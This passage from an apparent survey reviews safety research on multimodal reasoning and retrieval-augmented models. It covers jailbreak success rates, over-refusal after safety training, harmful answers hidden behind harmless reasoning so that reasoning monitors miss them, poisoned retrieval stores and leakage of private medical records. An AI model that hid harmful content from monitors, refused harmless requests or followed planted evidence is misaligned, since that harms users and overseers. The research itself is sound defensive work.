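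| Mulberry-Llama | Llama 3.2-Vision-11B | +15.1 | +0.6 |
| R1-Onevision | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +12.6 | −12.6 |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | Kimi-VL | +10.6 | +10.9 |
| LlamaV-o1 | Llama 3.2-Vision-11B | +9.0 | −3.2 |
| LMM-R1 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +3.9 | −3.0 |
| MM-Eureka | InternVL2.5-8B | −0.6 | 0.0 |

Three of the models started from the same version of Llama, but their safety losses range from 9 to 30 points, so the training recipe matters a great deal. LMM-R1 and MM-Eureka, which changed least, both learned through reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. This is only weak evidence that such training preserves safety, since a version of MM-Eureka built on Qwen2.5-VL lost safety in another study.

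Lou and colleagues also conclude that long reasoning can improve safety on implicit risks. Their best example is Kimi-VL-Thinking, whose share of safe answers on SIUO rose from 25.0% to 35.9%, a gain of about 18 of the 167 questions. But the only other model that improved on SIUO gained a single question. On the conversational part of MSSBench, Kimi-VL-Thinking handled 23.7% of the dangerous situations correctly, up from 8.7%, while its score on the safe ones fell from 91.7% to 83.3%. Some of its gain therefore probably comes from general caution.

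To see how much the images contributed to these failures, Lou and colleagues replaced them with written descriptions from Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Attack success on MM-SafetyBench fell for six of the eight models tested this way, including R1-Onevision (from 79.6% to 65.0%). For Llama 3.2-Vision, it rose from 38.5% to 58.5% on MM-SafetyBench and from 5.7% to 44.3% on JailBreaKV. Most of these models recognise harm better in text than in images. ECSO relies on this when it replaces an image with a caption, but a developer would have to check it for each model.

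Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMLRM*, report a larger loss of safety. They compared five open reasoning models with their base models and had GPT-4o-mini rate each output for harm from 0 to 5. The share of outputs rated 4 or 5 rose from 28.2% for the base models to 59.5% for the reasoning models. When they judged only the final answers, the rise was still 25.9 points, so harmful text in the reasoning explains little of the increase.

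The two studies' results probably differ because they used different kinds of requests. Base models mostly refused harmful requests written as plain text, but many jailbreaks already worked on them. For plain-text requests on MM-SafetyBench topics, the average harm rating was 1.5 for Qwen2.5-VL and 3.6 for R1-Onevision. With jailbreaks, the ratings were 3.6 and 4.2. Lou and colleagues measured only jailbreaks, where the base models' safety was already lower and had less room to fall.

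Fang and colleagues describe Mulberry-Llama as safer than its base model and as a possible blueprint for safe reasoning models. It was safer on plain requests, but under the MM-SafetyBench jailbreaks its outputs were more harmful than the base model's in nine of the ten categories. The nearly 25-fold increase in attack success that they report comes from one model, R1-Onevision, on requests about illegal activity. The average increase in that category was 3.79-fold.

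### Working out where a photograph was taken

Correct reasoning can also do harm by exposing private information. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photographs in California, including selfies and pictures of private homes, and asked 13 models to work out where each one was taken from clues such as house numbers, architecture and plants. A privacy test should penalise a correct address, even though a truthfulness test would reward it.

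California law treats a location as sensitive if it places someone within a radius of 1,850 feet (564 metres). The reasoning models came that close 11.6% of the time on their first guess and 15.0% of the time with three guesses. GPT-5 reached 22.0% with three guesses. The Claude models seldom gave a usable address, which suggests that a model with this ability need not use it. Excluding the Claude models, the reasoning models were about twice as accurate as non-experts recruited online, who could search the internet. Accuracy was lower around private homes than in public places, and lowest when the clue was a reflection in a car or window.

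The models differ in much more than whether they reason, so their scores don't isolate the effect of reasoning. The researchers' own tool, GeoMiner, gives more direct evidence. It extracts clues in one stage and reasons from them in another, and this division improved the location guesses.

### Safety examples rewritten with reasoning

Lou and colleagues also tried to train reasoning about risk directly. They built a dataset called TiS from VLGuard and SPA-VL, two datasets whose answers contain no reasoning. TiS has 4,394 examples, 977 of which are harmless requests.

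DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the reasoning, cannot process images, so Qwen2.5-VL-72B first described each one. DeepSeek-R1 then received the description, the question, the original answer and safety rules for the relevant type of harm, and wrote reasoning to support the answer. DeepSeek-V3 and human annotators removed examples in which the reasoning and the answer disagreed. They also replaced the word "caption" with "image", so that a model trained on the data would write as if it were working directly from the image.

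Lou and colleagues fine-tuned two reasoning models on TiS, once with the reasoning and once with the answers alone. Lower is better in the first three rows and higher in the last two:

| Test | R1-Onevision: before | Answers only | With reasoning | LLaVA-CoT: before | Answers only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 72.2 | 20.8 | 15.8 | 84.8 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 79.6 | 16.4 | 21.8 | 72.3 | 6.7 | 8.9 |
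| JailBreaKV | 32.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.6 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| SIUO | 17.3 | 63.5 | 71.3 | 27.0 | 67.7 | 74.9 |
| MSSBench | 48.9 | 63.9 | 66.3 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 59.2 |

The answers alone produced most of the improvement, including 46 of R1-Onevision's 54 points on SIUO. The reasoning added the other 8 or so points there, or 13 questions. The reasoning helped LLaVA-CoT most on FigStep, where it lowered attack success by another 16 points.

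On MM-SafetyBench, R1-Onevision and LLaVA-CoT both did slightly worse with chain-of-thought reasoning. Lou and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning led the models to treat some harmful requests as neutral. However, an appendix table swaps the two models' scores with reasoning. If the appendix is right, reasoning helped R1-Onevision and made LLaVA-CoT 15 points worse.

Reasoning also changed how the models refused. In one SIUO question, a user plans to eat a huge pile of hamburgers within 24 hours on a livestream and wants an advertising slogan. LLaVA-CoT trained on answers alone declined in one sentence, while the version trained with reasoning declined and explained the risk of choking and digestive problems. The explanation is more useful, though some people would want the slogan with a warning.

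### The same safety data with and without reasoning

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison for MultiTrust-X on a model that had not been trained to reason. They took VLGuard's 2,000 safety examples and had GPT-4o write reasoning to go in front of each answer, leaving the answers themselves unchanged. LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on the two versions scored as follows, with higher better throughout:

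| Task | Answers only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Basic recognition | 66.05 | 70.03 |
| Advanced reasoning about images | 50.79 | 54.97 |
| Jailbreaks written as pictures of text | 100.00 | 99.75 |
| Jailbreaks combining text and images | 99.90 | 98.91 |
| Jailbreaks in text alone | 100.00 | 98.75 |

Chain-of-thought reasoning recovered about four points on each of the two ability tasks and worsened jailbreak results by at most 1.25 points. On advanced reasoning about images, it recovered less than half of what the model had lost in safety training, and slightly less than adding 2,000 ordinary examples to the plain VLGuard data did.

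Zhang and colleagues then built their own method, Reasoning-Enhanced Safety Alignment (RESA), from the rewritten data. They report a MultiTrust-X average of 69.66, the highest for any open model. That version also has the noise-resistant FARE encoder:

| Training data | Ordinary examples added | Original encoder | FARE encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard with reasoning (RESA) | 0 | 65.25 | 69.66 |
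| VLGuard with reasoning (RESA) | 10,000 | 66.29 | 68.00 |
| VLGuard, answers only | 5,000 | 67.40 | Not reported |

With the original encoder, both versions of RESA score below plain VLGuard. Swapping the encoder raised the first version's adversarial robustness from 33.8 to 76.0. Adversarial robustness is one of ten equally weighted sub-aspects, so this increase adds 4.2 points to the average, nearly all of the 4.4-point gain. Plain VLGuard might have gained as much from the same encoder.

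RESA also has strengths that the averages don't show. With ordinary examples added, it scored 54.5 on unaided truthfulness, compared with 48.0 for VLGuard, though it had twice as much ordinary data. It lost 15 points on bias and preference, but that test rewards a model for declining to take sides, and refusing less often there may not be a serious fault. Its loss of 10 points on unfamiliar kinds of image is harder to excuse. The case for reasoning is therefore that it preserves some of a model's usefulness during safety training. The comparison on identical data is the best evidence for this.

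### Rewards for correct reasoning about risk

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate reasoning about safety but doesn't check whether the model's own reasoning is right. In *SafeGRPO*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) check it with fixed rules. They collected about 3,000 image-request pairs, mostly from VLGuard and SPA-VL, and had GPT-5 rate the safety of the image, the request and the two together. They kept only the pairs with clear and confident ratings.

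During training, the model describes the image and then labels the image, the text and the combination as safe or unsafe. It should refuse if the combination is unsafe and answer otherwise. The reward is

$$R = \mathbb{I}_{\text{format}} \times \big(0.5\,R_{\text{tag}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{behavior}}\big).$$

$\mathbb{I}_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{tag}}$ is 0 if the model labels the combination incorrectly; otherwise it is 0.5, plus 0.25 for each of the other two labels the model gets right. $R_{\text{behavior}}$ is 1 only if the model labels the combination correctly and also refuses or answers as it should.

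Suppose a photograph shows bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner, and the user asks how to use them together. The image and the question are each harmless alone, but mixing the two products releases toxic gas. A response that wrongly labels the image unsafe, gets the other labels right and refuses scores $0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.875$. A response that gets all three labels right but still gives the mixing instructions scores 0.5. A response that labels the combination safe scores 0.

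Training uses GRPO, as Pragma-VL does, with groups of eight responses. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four responses earn 1 and four earn 0, the advantages are +1 and −1, and training makes the better four more likely. If all eight earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the rule-based rewards.

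Rong and colleagues compared the result with SFT on VLGuard and on TiS. The safety scores come from GPT-4o-mini, which rated each answer from 0 to 10, and the table puts them on a scale of 100:

| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | FigStep safety | SIUO safety | Harmless MOSSBench requests refused (%) | Average of five general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 86.5 | 21.0 | 78.0 |
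| VLGuard | 97.3 | 90.5 | 95.0 | 16.9 |
| TiS | 98.3 | 88.8 | 64.0 | 52.0 |
| SafeGRPO | 99.6 | 94.3 | 20.0 | 78.8 |

SafeGRPO improved safety without the over-refusal that both SFT datasets caused. The result was similar for the 4B version of the model, where refusals of harmless requests fell from 27.0% to 24.3% under SafeGRPO but rose to 68.7% under TiS. So reasoning in the training data doesn't by itself prevent over-refusal. A likely reason SafeGRPO did better is that its reward penalises refusing a safe request as much as answering an unsafe one.

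The comparison puts the SFT datasets at a disadvantage. Rong and colleagues updated all of the language model's weights over three passes through the data, whereas Lou and colleagues trained small added matrices (LoRA) for one and a half passes. Some of the apparent loss of ability also comes from the format of the answers. After VLGuard training, the 8B model scored 19.2% on POPE, where guessing yes or no would give about 50%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer.

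SafeGRPO's rules also don't measure the quality of responses. A program identifies refusals by looking for words such as "sorry" and "cannot". Any other response to a safe request earns the full behaviour reward, while only a refusal earns it for an unsafe request. In one SIUO example, the user's message hints at self-harm. The untrained model offered comfort, and the trained model recognised the risk but refused. Rong and colleagues count this as an improvement, but a person in that position needs support as well as recognition of the danger.

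### Correcting the reasoning as the model writes it

A developer can also intervene in the reasoning without retraining the model. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeThink, a method that uses a separate safety model, Llama-Guard-3, to score each step of the reasoning. If a step scores below a threshold, SafeThink discards it, inserts the words "Wait, think safely" and has the model continue from there.

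The researchers chose that phrase from a list of short corrections written by GPT-4. For a request $x$ and the reasoning so far $z_{<t}$, they wanted the phrase $s$ that solves

$$\min_{s}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, z_{<t}, s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, z_{<t})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big[R_{\text{safe}} \ge \tau\big] \ge \rho.$$

Here $R_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety score of the next step, $\tau$ is the threshold, and $\rho$ is the required probability of reaching it. The phrase should make a safe next step likely enough while changing the model's other predictions as little as possible. "Wait, think again" failed this test, so asking the model to reconsider without mentioning safety was not enough. Sampling up to 20 alternative steps and keeping the safest one also failed, because under a jailbreak the models almost never produced a safe step unprompted.

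Ghosal and colleagues tested SafeThink on six open models. On Hades, a benchmark of image-based jailbreaks, SafeThink cut the attack success rate against R1-Onevision from 69.1% to 5.7%, well below the 19.1% for its base model. Intervening in only the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough, probably because the early steps determine whether a model complies and the later ones elaborate.

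They also compared SafeThink with ZeroThink, which suppresses the reasoning altogether:

| Defence | Average attack success (%) | Average accuracy on MathVista (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 63.5 |
| ZeroThink | 31.1 | 54.4 |
| SafeThink | 5.3 | 63.5 |

When the models answered without any reasoning, 31% of attacks still succeeded, which supports SafeMLRM's finding that the answers themselves had become less safe. SafeThink's results may be somewhat optimistic, since Ghosal and colleagues chose the phrase using samples from the four benchmarks on which they report results. MathVista's mathematical problems about images are unlikely to trigger a safety monitor, so sensitive but harmless requests would be a harder test of usefulness.

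### Asking the user for missing information

Even careful reasoning cannot settle a question that depends on something only the user knows. Suppose the photograph again shows bleach and acidic cleaner, but the user writes only "follow the instructions on the labels". The user may intend to use one product or both. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to ask the user. Deng and colleagues instead have the model infer the user's likely intent from the evidence it already has.

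Their method, SAFE-PRO, calculates a score after each reasoning step:

$$u = 0.5 \times \text{uncertainty} + 0.5 \times \text{risk}$$

The score $u$ is the average of uncertainty and risk, which both run from 0 to 1. Uncertainty measures how improbable the model's wording was according to its own probabilities. Risk is a small network's estimate, based on the model's internal state, of the chance that this line of reasoning will end in a harmful answer. The model asks a question when $u$ reaches 0.65. With an uncertainty of 0.6 and a risk of 0.8, the score is 0.70 and the model asks. With an uncertainty of 0.1 and a risk of 0.95, the score is only 0.525 and the model continues without asking. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the rule cannot make the model stop and ask when it is confident about a dangerous step.

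The training dialogues come in pairs. In one, a simulated user gives a harmless reply and the model should help. In the other, the user confirms the dangerous plan and the model should refuse and explain. The reward gives most weight to safety and subtracts points for refusing harmless requests. These are the results on test dialogues in which the user confirms a dangerous plan, and on MOSSBench:

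| Model | Dialogues ending in a harmful answer (%) | Harmless MOSSBench requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.7 | 21.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.2 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SRPO, an earlier method that trains only the reasoning | 41.2 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SAFE-PRO, no questions | 38.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SAFE-PRO, no penalty for over-refusal | 18.0 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SAFE-PRO | 15.8 | 19.7 |

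Asking questions accounts for most of the safety gain. The full method asked an average of 0.62 questions in dialogues that reached a safe and complete answer, so it did not interrupt constantly. Cai and colleagues attribute the low refusal rate to asking instead of refusing, but the method also needs the penalty for over-refusal. Without that penalty, the model could still ask questions but refused 33.5% of harmless requests, more than the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B (24.6%).

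A question protects people who don't realise their plan is dangerous, but offers little protection against someone who does, because that person can claim to want only one of the two products. The simulated users in these tests openly confirm their dangerous plans, so the harmful-answer rate provides little evidence about deliberate misuse. Cai and colleagues also built the test dialogues with the same process as the training data, and the proprietary models in their comparison date from 2024.

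### Does the written reasoning drive the answer?

A developer who monitors a model by reading its reasoning needs that reasoning to reflect how the model reached its answer. Fang and colleagues measured how often harmful reasoning and harmful answers occurred together in 1,000 jailbreak attempts on three open models. When the reasoning was harmful, the answer was harmful 90.9% of the time, and 93.7% of harmful answers followed harmful reasoning.

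*Think in Safety* shows that how closely the safety of the answer matches the safety of the reasoning depends on the type of request. On MM-SafetyBench, R1-Onevision gave a harmful answer after 91% of its harmful chains of thought and only 13% of its harmless ones. On FigStep the figures were 75% and 68%, so harmless reasoning barely indicated that the answer would be harmless. QVQ-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, gave a harmful answer after harmless reasoning in 46.6% of all its FigStep attempts. FigStep asks the model to fill in a list, so the model can plan the list in neutral words and put the harmful details only in the answer. In other cases, the models identified the harm, reasoned that the request was fictional or educational, and complied.

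Safety training can make this monitoring problem worse even as it reduces harm. After training on TiS, R1-Onevision gave a harmful answer in 15.8% of FigStep attempts. In nearly all of these (15.6% of attempts), the reasoning was harmless, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would miss them.

Changing a model's reasoning gives better evidence that it affects the answer than comparing the two does, since the same internal tendency could produce both. SafeThink shows that inserting a few words into the reasoning can change the answer. But those words mention safety, so they may work like any other safety instruction, whatever the model reasons afterwards. Shayegani and colleagues tested VisionReasoner-7B, which is a clear case of reasoning with little influence on the answer. On most stereotype questions its reasoning favoured refusal, but the model pointed at someone anyway.

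The training data gives another reason for doubt, because for both TiS and RESA, the model that wrote the reasoning already had the answer. In one RESA example, a user wants to share a picture of a political book to raise awareness, and VLGuard's answer is to refuse. GPT-4o then supplied reasons for the refusal, such as the risk of online harassment and misinformation. A model trained on such examples could decide to refuse because of a superficial cue, such as the opening word of the question, and then write a plausible justification.

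SafeGRPO's labels are easier to check, but a correct label does not show what evidence the model used. One could test this by changing a label in the finished reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. This is difficult for outsiders to do with proprietary models because, as Lou and colleagues note, the models' safeguards hinder access to the reasoning, particularly on safety questions. Of these groups, only Luo and colleagues tested proprietary models as recent as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they tested only location guessing. The findings about jailbreaks and over-refusal may therefore not hold for the frontier models of late 2026.

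## Experiments with retrieval augmentation

Chain-of-thought reasoning draws only on the model's input and what it learned in training. Retrieval augmentation adds documents or images from an outside source to the input before the model answers. This can supply a missing fact, but it can also make the model replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Preference tuning reduces that side effect, so the two medical systems described below combine it with retrieval.

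### From a scan to an answer

Suppose a doctor uploads a chest X-ray and asks whether it shows a nodule, a small rounded growth in the lung. The model can search a store of reports on other patients' scans. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *RULE*, describe a system that would answer in these steps:

| Step | In the example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | An image encoder turns the X-ray into a vector. A text encoder has already done the same for every report | The vector captures the general look of the lungs but misses a small nodule |
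| Search | The system finds the reports whose vectors are closest to the X-ray's | The store has no similar case, or the closest report contains a mistake |
| Select | It keeps the best few reports | Too few leave out the fact that matters; too many bring in irrelevant findings |
| Add | It puts the reports into the prompt with the X-ray and the question | Long reports distract the model |
| Answer | The model writes "yes" or "no" | It copies another patient's finding without checking the X-ray |

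RULE searches with the picture alone. The question plays no part until the reports are in the prompt, so the closest report may describe similar lungs and never mention nodules. Other systems search with the question too. Abootorabi, Zobeiri and colleagues (2025), in *Ask in Any Modality*, a survey of the field, give a general form:

$$X = \{d_i \mid s(e_q, z_i) \ge \tau\}, \qquad r = G(q, X)$$

Here $e_q$ is the vector for the user's query $q$, $z_i$ is the vector for the stored item $d_i$, and $s$ scores how relevant the item is to the query. The system keeps every item whose score reaches the threshold $\tau$, and the model $G$ writes the response $r$ from the query and those items.

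*MMed-RAG* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a later system from the same group as RULE, looks for a sudden drop in similarity instead. It sorts the items by their similarity scores $S_i$ and cuts the list where $u_i = \log(S_i/S_{i+1})$ exceeds a threshold. If the five closest reports score 0.82, 0.80, 0.78, 0.52 and 0.50, the values of $u$ are 0.02, 0.03, 0.41 and 0.04. With a threshold of 0.2, the system keeps the first three reports. This removes weak matches, but a close match can still be wrong for the patient.

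### Accuracy with and without retrieval

Both systems use LLaVA-Med-1.5 7B, a medical version of LLaVA. For the tests, GPT-4 turned medical reports into yes/no questions. These are RULE's accuracies, in percent:

| Version | IU-Xray (chest) | Harvard-FairVLMed (eye) | MIMIC-CXR (chest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 75.5 | 63.0 | 75.8 |
| No retrieval, beam search | 76.9 | 80.9 | 81.6 |
| Plain retrieval | 77.2 | 66.2 | 67.4 |
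| Retrieval with a calibrated number of reports | 78.6 | 80.6 | 76.5 |
| Plain retrieval and preference tuning | 84.1 | 84.8 | 80.1 |
| Calibrated number and preference tuning (RULE) | 87.8 | 87.1 | 83.9 |

Plain retrieval raised accuracy slightly on two datasets but lowered it by more than eight points on MIMIC-CXR, where the reports are long. On MIMIC-CXR, 58.7% of the errors with retrieval were on questions that the model had answered correctly without it, compared with about 47% on the other two datasets. If the MIMIC-CXR figure and the accuracies describe the same run, retrieval changed about 19% of all answers on that dataset from right to wrong and about 11% from wrong to right.

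RULE counters this in two ways. It first chooses how many reports, $k$, to fetch, by measuring the error rate $r_k$ for each candidate number on $n$ validation questions. It accepts a number only if a statistical test makes it unlikely that the true error rate is above a chosen limit $\alpha$. The test uses the smaller of two bounds, one of which is

$$p_k = \exp\!\big(-n\,h(r_k, \alpha)\big), \qquad h(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

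With 200 questions and an error limit of 25%, an observed error rate of 12% gives $p \approx 0.00003$, and a rate of 20% gives 0.25. If there are ten candidates and the developer accepts a 5% chance of a mistake overall, each candidate needs a $p$ of at most 0.005, so only the 12% result passes. The guarantee covers the average over many questions, not any one patient, and it assumes that new cases resemble the validation data.

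The second remedy is preference tuning with DPO. Xia and colleagues collected questions that the model answered correctly without retrieval but incorrectly with retrieved reports. They then trained the model to prefer the correct answer over the incorrect one. This training accounts for most of the gain over plain retrieval on all three datasets.

It is less clear how much of RULE's final accuracy depends on retrieval, because the comparison has no preference-tuned model that answers without reports. The training also supplies correct answers to medical questions, which could help by itself. The baseline is also easy to beat. Beam search, which follows several possible answers at once and keeps the most probable, raised accuracy on the eye images by 18 points without retrieval or training. RULE gains 10.9, 6.2 and 2.4 points over beam search.

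MMed-RAG adds a classifier that recognises the type of image and picks a search model trained for radiology, pathology or ophthalmology. Its preference pairs teach three things:

- to use a report that corrects a mistake;
- to ignore a report that would spoil a right answer;
- to look at the image, by treating a right answer as the rejected one when the model gave it for an unrelated, noisy picture.

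The last kind resembles the image comparison in mDPO.

Better retrieval improved LLaVA-Med even before preference tuning, which then added a good deal more. On IU-Xray, the specialised search raised the model's score, an average of accuracy and two related measures, from 69.0 to 77.1. Removing weak matches raised it to 79.6, and preference tuning then raised it to 85.8. On the eye images, preference tuning contributed 11.4 of the 20.6 points gained.

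Xia and colleagues also report that over-reliance on retrieved text fell from 43.3% to 8.4%. They define this figure in one place as a share of the answers that were originally right and in another as a share of all errors. The drop is large under either definition, but the second fits better with RULE's 47% on the same eye dataset.

RULE and MMed-RAG report headline gains in "factual accuracy" of 47.4% and 43.8%, but these figures are less informative because they combine answering questions with writing reports. MMed-RAG's figure is the average of an 18.5% improvement on questions and a 69.1% improvement on reports. The report scores mostly measure how closely the wording matches a human report, and a report can match closely and still get the diagnosis wrong.

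### Better evidence, or none

Retrieval can mislead a model even when the evidence looks convincing. *Multimodal Adaptive Retrieval Augmented Generation through Internal Representation Learning* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a plant's family. Without retrieval, the model correctly named the mint family. After an image search returned pictures of horehound, it answered "the horehound family". Horehound belongs to the mint family, so the search results were close, but the model drew the wrong conclusion from them.

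Their remedy is a small classifier that reads the model's internal vectors and predicts whether the retrieved images will help or harm. They tested it on three sets of questions that need outside knowledge. These are the accuracies on two of them, in percent, with a few worked examples in every prompt:

| Model | Questions | No retrieval | Always retrieve | Classifier decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
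| Idefics2-8B | OK-VQA | 58.7 | 56.7 | 60.1 |
| Idefics2-8B | InfoSeek | 14.2 | 17.2 | 20.3 |
| Idefics3-8B | OK-VQA | 46.0 | 56.6 | 58.3 |
| Idefics3-8B | InfoSeek | 8.5 | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | OK-VQA | 58.5 | 62.2 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | InfoSeek | 15.9 | 23.3 | 23.9 |

The classifier beat constant retrieval in all nine combinations of model and question set, but by less than a point in six of them. Some of the apparent benefit of retrieval comes from a weak baseline. Without the worked examples, Qwen2-VL scored 19.9% on InfoSeek and Idefics3 scored 12.5%.

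The method does not reduce searching, because the classifier needs the model's vectors both with and without the retrieved images, so the system must fetch and process the images before the classifier can decide whether to use them. The best policy varied by dataset. On OK-VQA, which relies on common sense, the model did better when it used the images only if the classifier predicted a clear benefit. On the other two datasets, which ask about particular species and landmarks, the model did better when it used the images unless the classifier predicted harm.

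A system can also re-rank the evidence, checking it more carefully before passing it on. CLIP, the usual search model, gives high scores to anything broadly similar, so a search for a child playing soccer may return any child or any soccer match. In *Re-ranking the Context for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Mortaheb, Khojastepour and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to score relevance directly, using 121,000 images, each paired with a true and a false statement. The model told true statements from false ones with about 88% accuracy, compared with 65% for CLIP.

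Scoring every stored image this way made retrieval 35 times slower. Having CLIP pick 20 candidates and re-ranking only those took 1.55 times as long as CLIP alone and raised the average relevance score by about 85%. But the model that did the ranking also produced that score, so an increase was almost certain. The measure of answer quality includes the same score, so the 88% is the more reliable result.

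*MODE-RAG* (Wei, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed to detect misleading text about videos. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B seems uncertain, the system lists what is visible, discards retrieved passages that conflict with it and checks the final answer. In one test, the video showed a person standing still on a snowboard, while the retrieved text described competitions and avalanches. The ordinary retrieval system's answer described a backflip and an escape from an avalanche. MODE-RAG's answer was that the person was preparing for winter sports and that the background of the event could not be determined.

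Across 1,000 videos, the average score rose from 4.40 to 5.45 out of 10, and answering took 1.42 times as long. The gain was 1.48 points when the retrieved text was plainly off topic, but only 0.60 when it was relevant but contained subtle errors. Subtle errors are probably the more common problem in a curated store. DeepSeek-V3.2 both wrote the misleading passages and graded the answers. The main comparison also doesn't test Qwen2.5-VL on the video alone, so ignoring the retrieved text might have worked as well.

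### Harmful requests

A store of trustworthy documents can still make a model less safe, because it may contain the answer to a dangerous question. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested this on language models without images. They asked five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions, with all the documents taken from Wikipedia. The table gives the share of questions that each model answered correctly, in percent, so lower is safer:

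| Model | No documents | One document has the answer | Related documents without the answer | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

The researchers also counted answers that at least two of three safety classifiers flagged as unsafe. These rates were lower, but they too peaked when a document contained the answer. The classifiers often disagreed, though they showed similar trends.

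When the documents were related to the question but didn't contain the answer, the rate of unsafe answers mostly fell back to about its usual level or below. The exception was Qwen-2.5-7B, which still gave more unsafe answers than usual. In one case, it refused a question when it had no documents, but when given related ones, it noted that they lacked the information and then gave harmful advice from memory. Its share of correct answers hardly rose, so many of its extra unsafe answers must have been harmful without giving the expected answer.

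Models gave the fewest unsafe answers when given unrelated documents, but this is weak evidence of caution. They often declined because the documents did not cover the subject, and they might comply if given a relevant document. A safety test without retrieval therefore does not reliably predict how safe the same model will be with retrieval.

The benchmark excludes commercial models because its questions would breach their terms of service, and it has not been extended to images. Even an irrelevant or blank image can change how often a model refuses, so a system that automatically adds retrieved images could make refusals more or less frequent. Running the same four conditions with images would show which effect occurs.

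### Planted evidence

Anyone who can add to the store, or publish where the system searches, can try to plant false evidence. In *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025), five planted image–text pairs among 481,782 made Claude 3.5 Sonnet give the attacker's answer 94% to 98% of the time. Some defences lowered the success rate but made the system less useful. *MM-PoisonRAG* (2025) reports that the search ranked planted entries first for 88.8% of questions in one benchmark and genuine entries first for 8.8%.

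Newer models are also vulnerable. In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted one altered picture for each question and left all text unchanged, so filters that check text could not detect the attack. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. With 30,000 other pictures in the store, the attack succeeded from start to finish in 40% to 65% of cases. Even on questions that a model could answer correctly from memory, the altered picture changed its answer to the attacker's more than 60% of the time on average. These much stronger models show the same over-reliance that RULE found.

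These rates may overstate the danger to a specialised store of pictures. The other 30,000 pictures were general photographs, so an altered picture of a bird rarely competed with a genuine picture of the same species. The system also fetched only one picture per question, so the model had nothing to compare it with. And the rates exclude the roughly one quarter of attempts in which the researchers failed to produce a usable picture.

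The filters that improve ordinary retrieval offer little protection against planted material. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested four filters, including a minimum similarity score and a check for unusual items, on IU-Xray, one of RULE's datasets. The planted material stayed effective against all four. Filtering by relevance does not establish whether a report is true. *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) describes defence against such attacks as underexplored.

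### Private records in the store

Retrieval creates a privacy risk that training on refusals was not designed for, because the system puts private records into the model's input. In *Beyond Text*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how much a user could extract from a store of medical images. Their requests led the system to fetch 101 different images, and Gemini 2.0 Flash reproduced 81 of them almost exactly by one measure of similarity and 46 by another. Models that write only text also leaked private data. Qwen2.5-VL-7B repeated most of the wording of 73 out of 75 handwritten notes.

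A user may also try to find out whether a particular picture is in the store, which for a medical scan could reveal that someone was a patient. In *Do Multimodal RAG Systems Leak Data?*, Al-Lawati and Wang (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Cosmos-Reason1-7B and InternVL3.5-8B. They used the models' answers to infer whether an exact copy was stored, and reached an F1 score of up to 0.993, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. On medical images the scores were between 0.89 and 0.95. On average, the models also reproduced the exact stored caption for 41% of medical images and 75% of others.

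Rotating the stored images lowered the attack's average F1 to 0.60. Since half of the test images were in the store, answering "yes" every time would score 0.67, so rotation made the attack much less effective. But it could also make the images less useful to honest users. Putting the user's picture before the retrieved ones in the prompt reduced leakage considerably with no obvious drawback. Re-ranking reduced the leakage of captions, while fetching more items increased it.

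None of these experiments tests the most direct safeguard, which is to limit each user's search to records that the user is allowed to see. This would keep all other records out of the prompt, so the model could not leak them from there, however it was trained.

### Fairness

None of the studies above measures whether retrieval changes how a system treats different patient groups. The search may find better matches for patients who resemble most of those in the store, and the retrieved reports may carry over biased judgments about earlier patients. RULE and MMed-RAG both used Harvard-FairVLMed, a dataset built for fairness research, but their main results give one accuracy for all patients. Splitting that figure by patient group, with and without retrieval, would be an easy first test.

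## Automated red-teaming as a test and as a source of training data

Researchers have to think of a test like that before they can run it. Automated red-teaming leaves part of this work to a model or search program, which looks for inputs that make another model fail. Most systems repeat the same loop:

1. A generator proposes a case, usually an image with a question or request.
2. The target, which is the model under test, answers.
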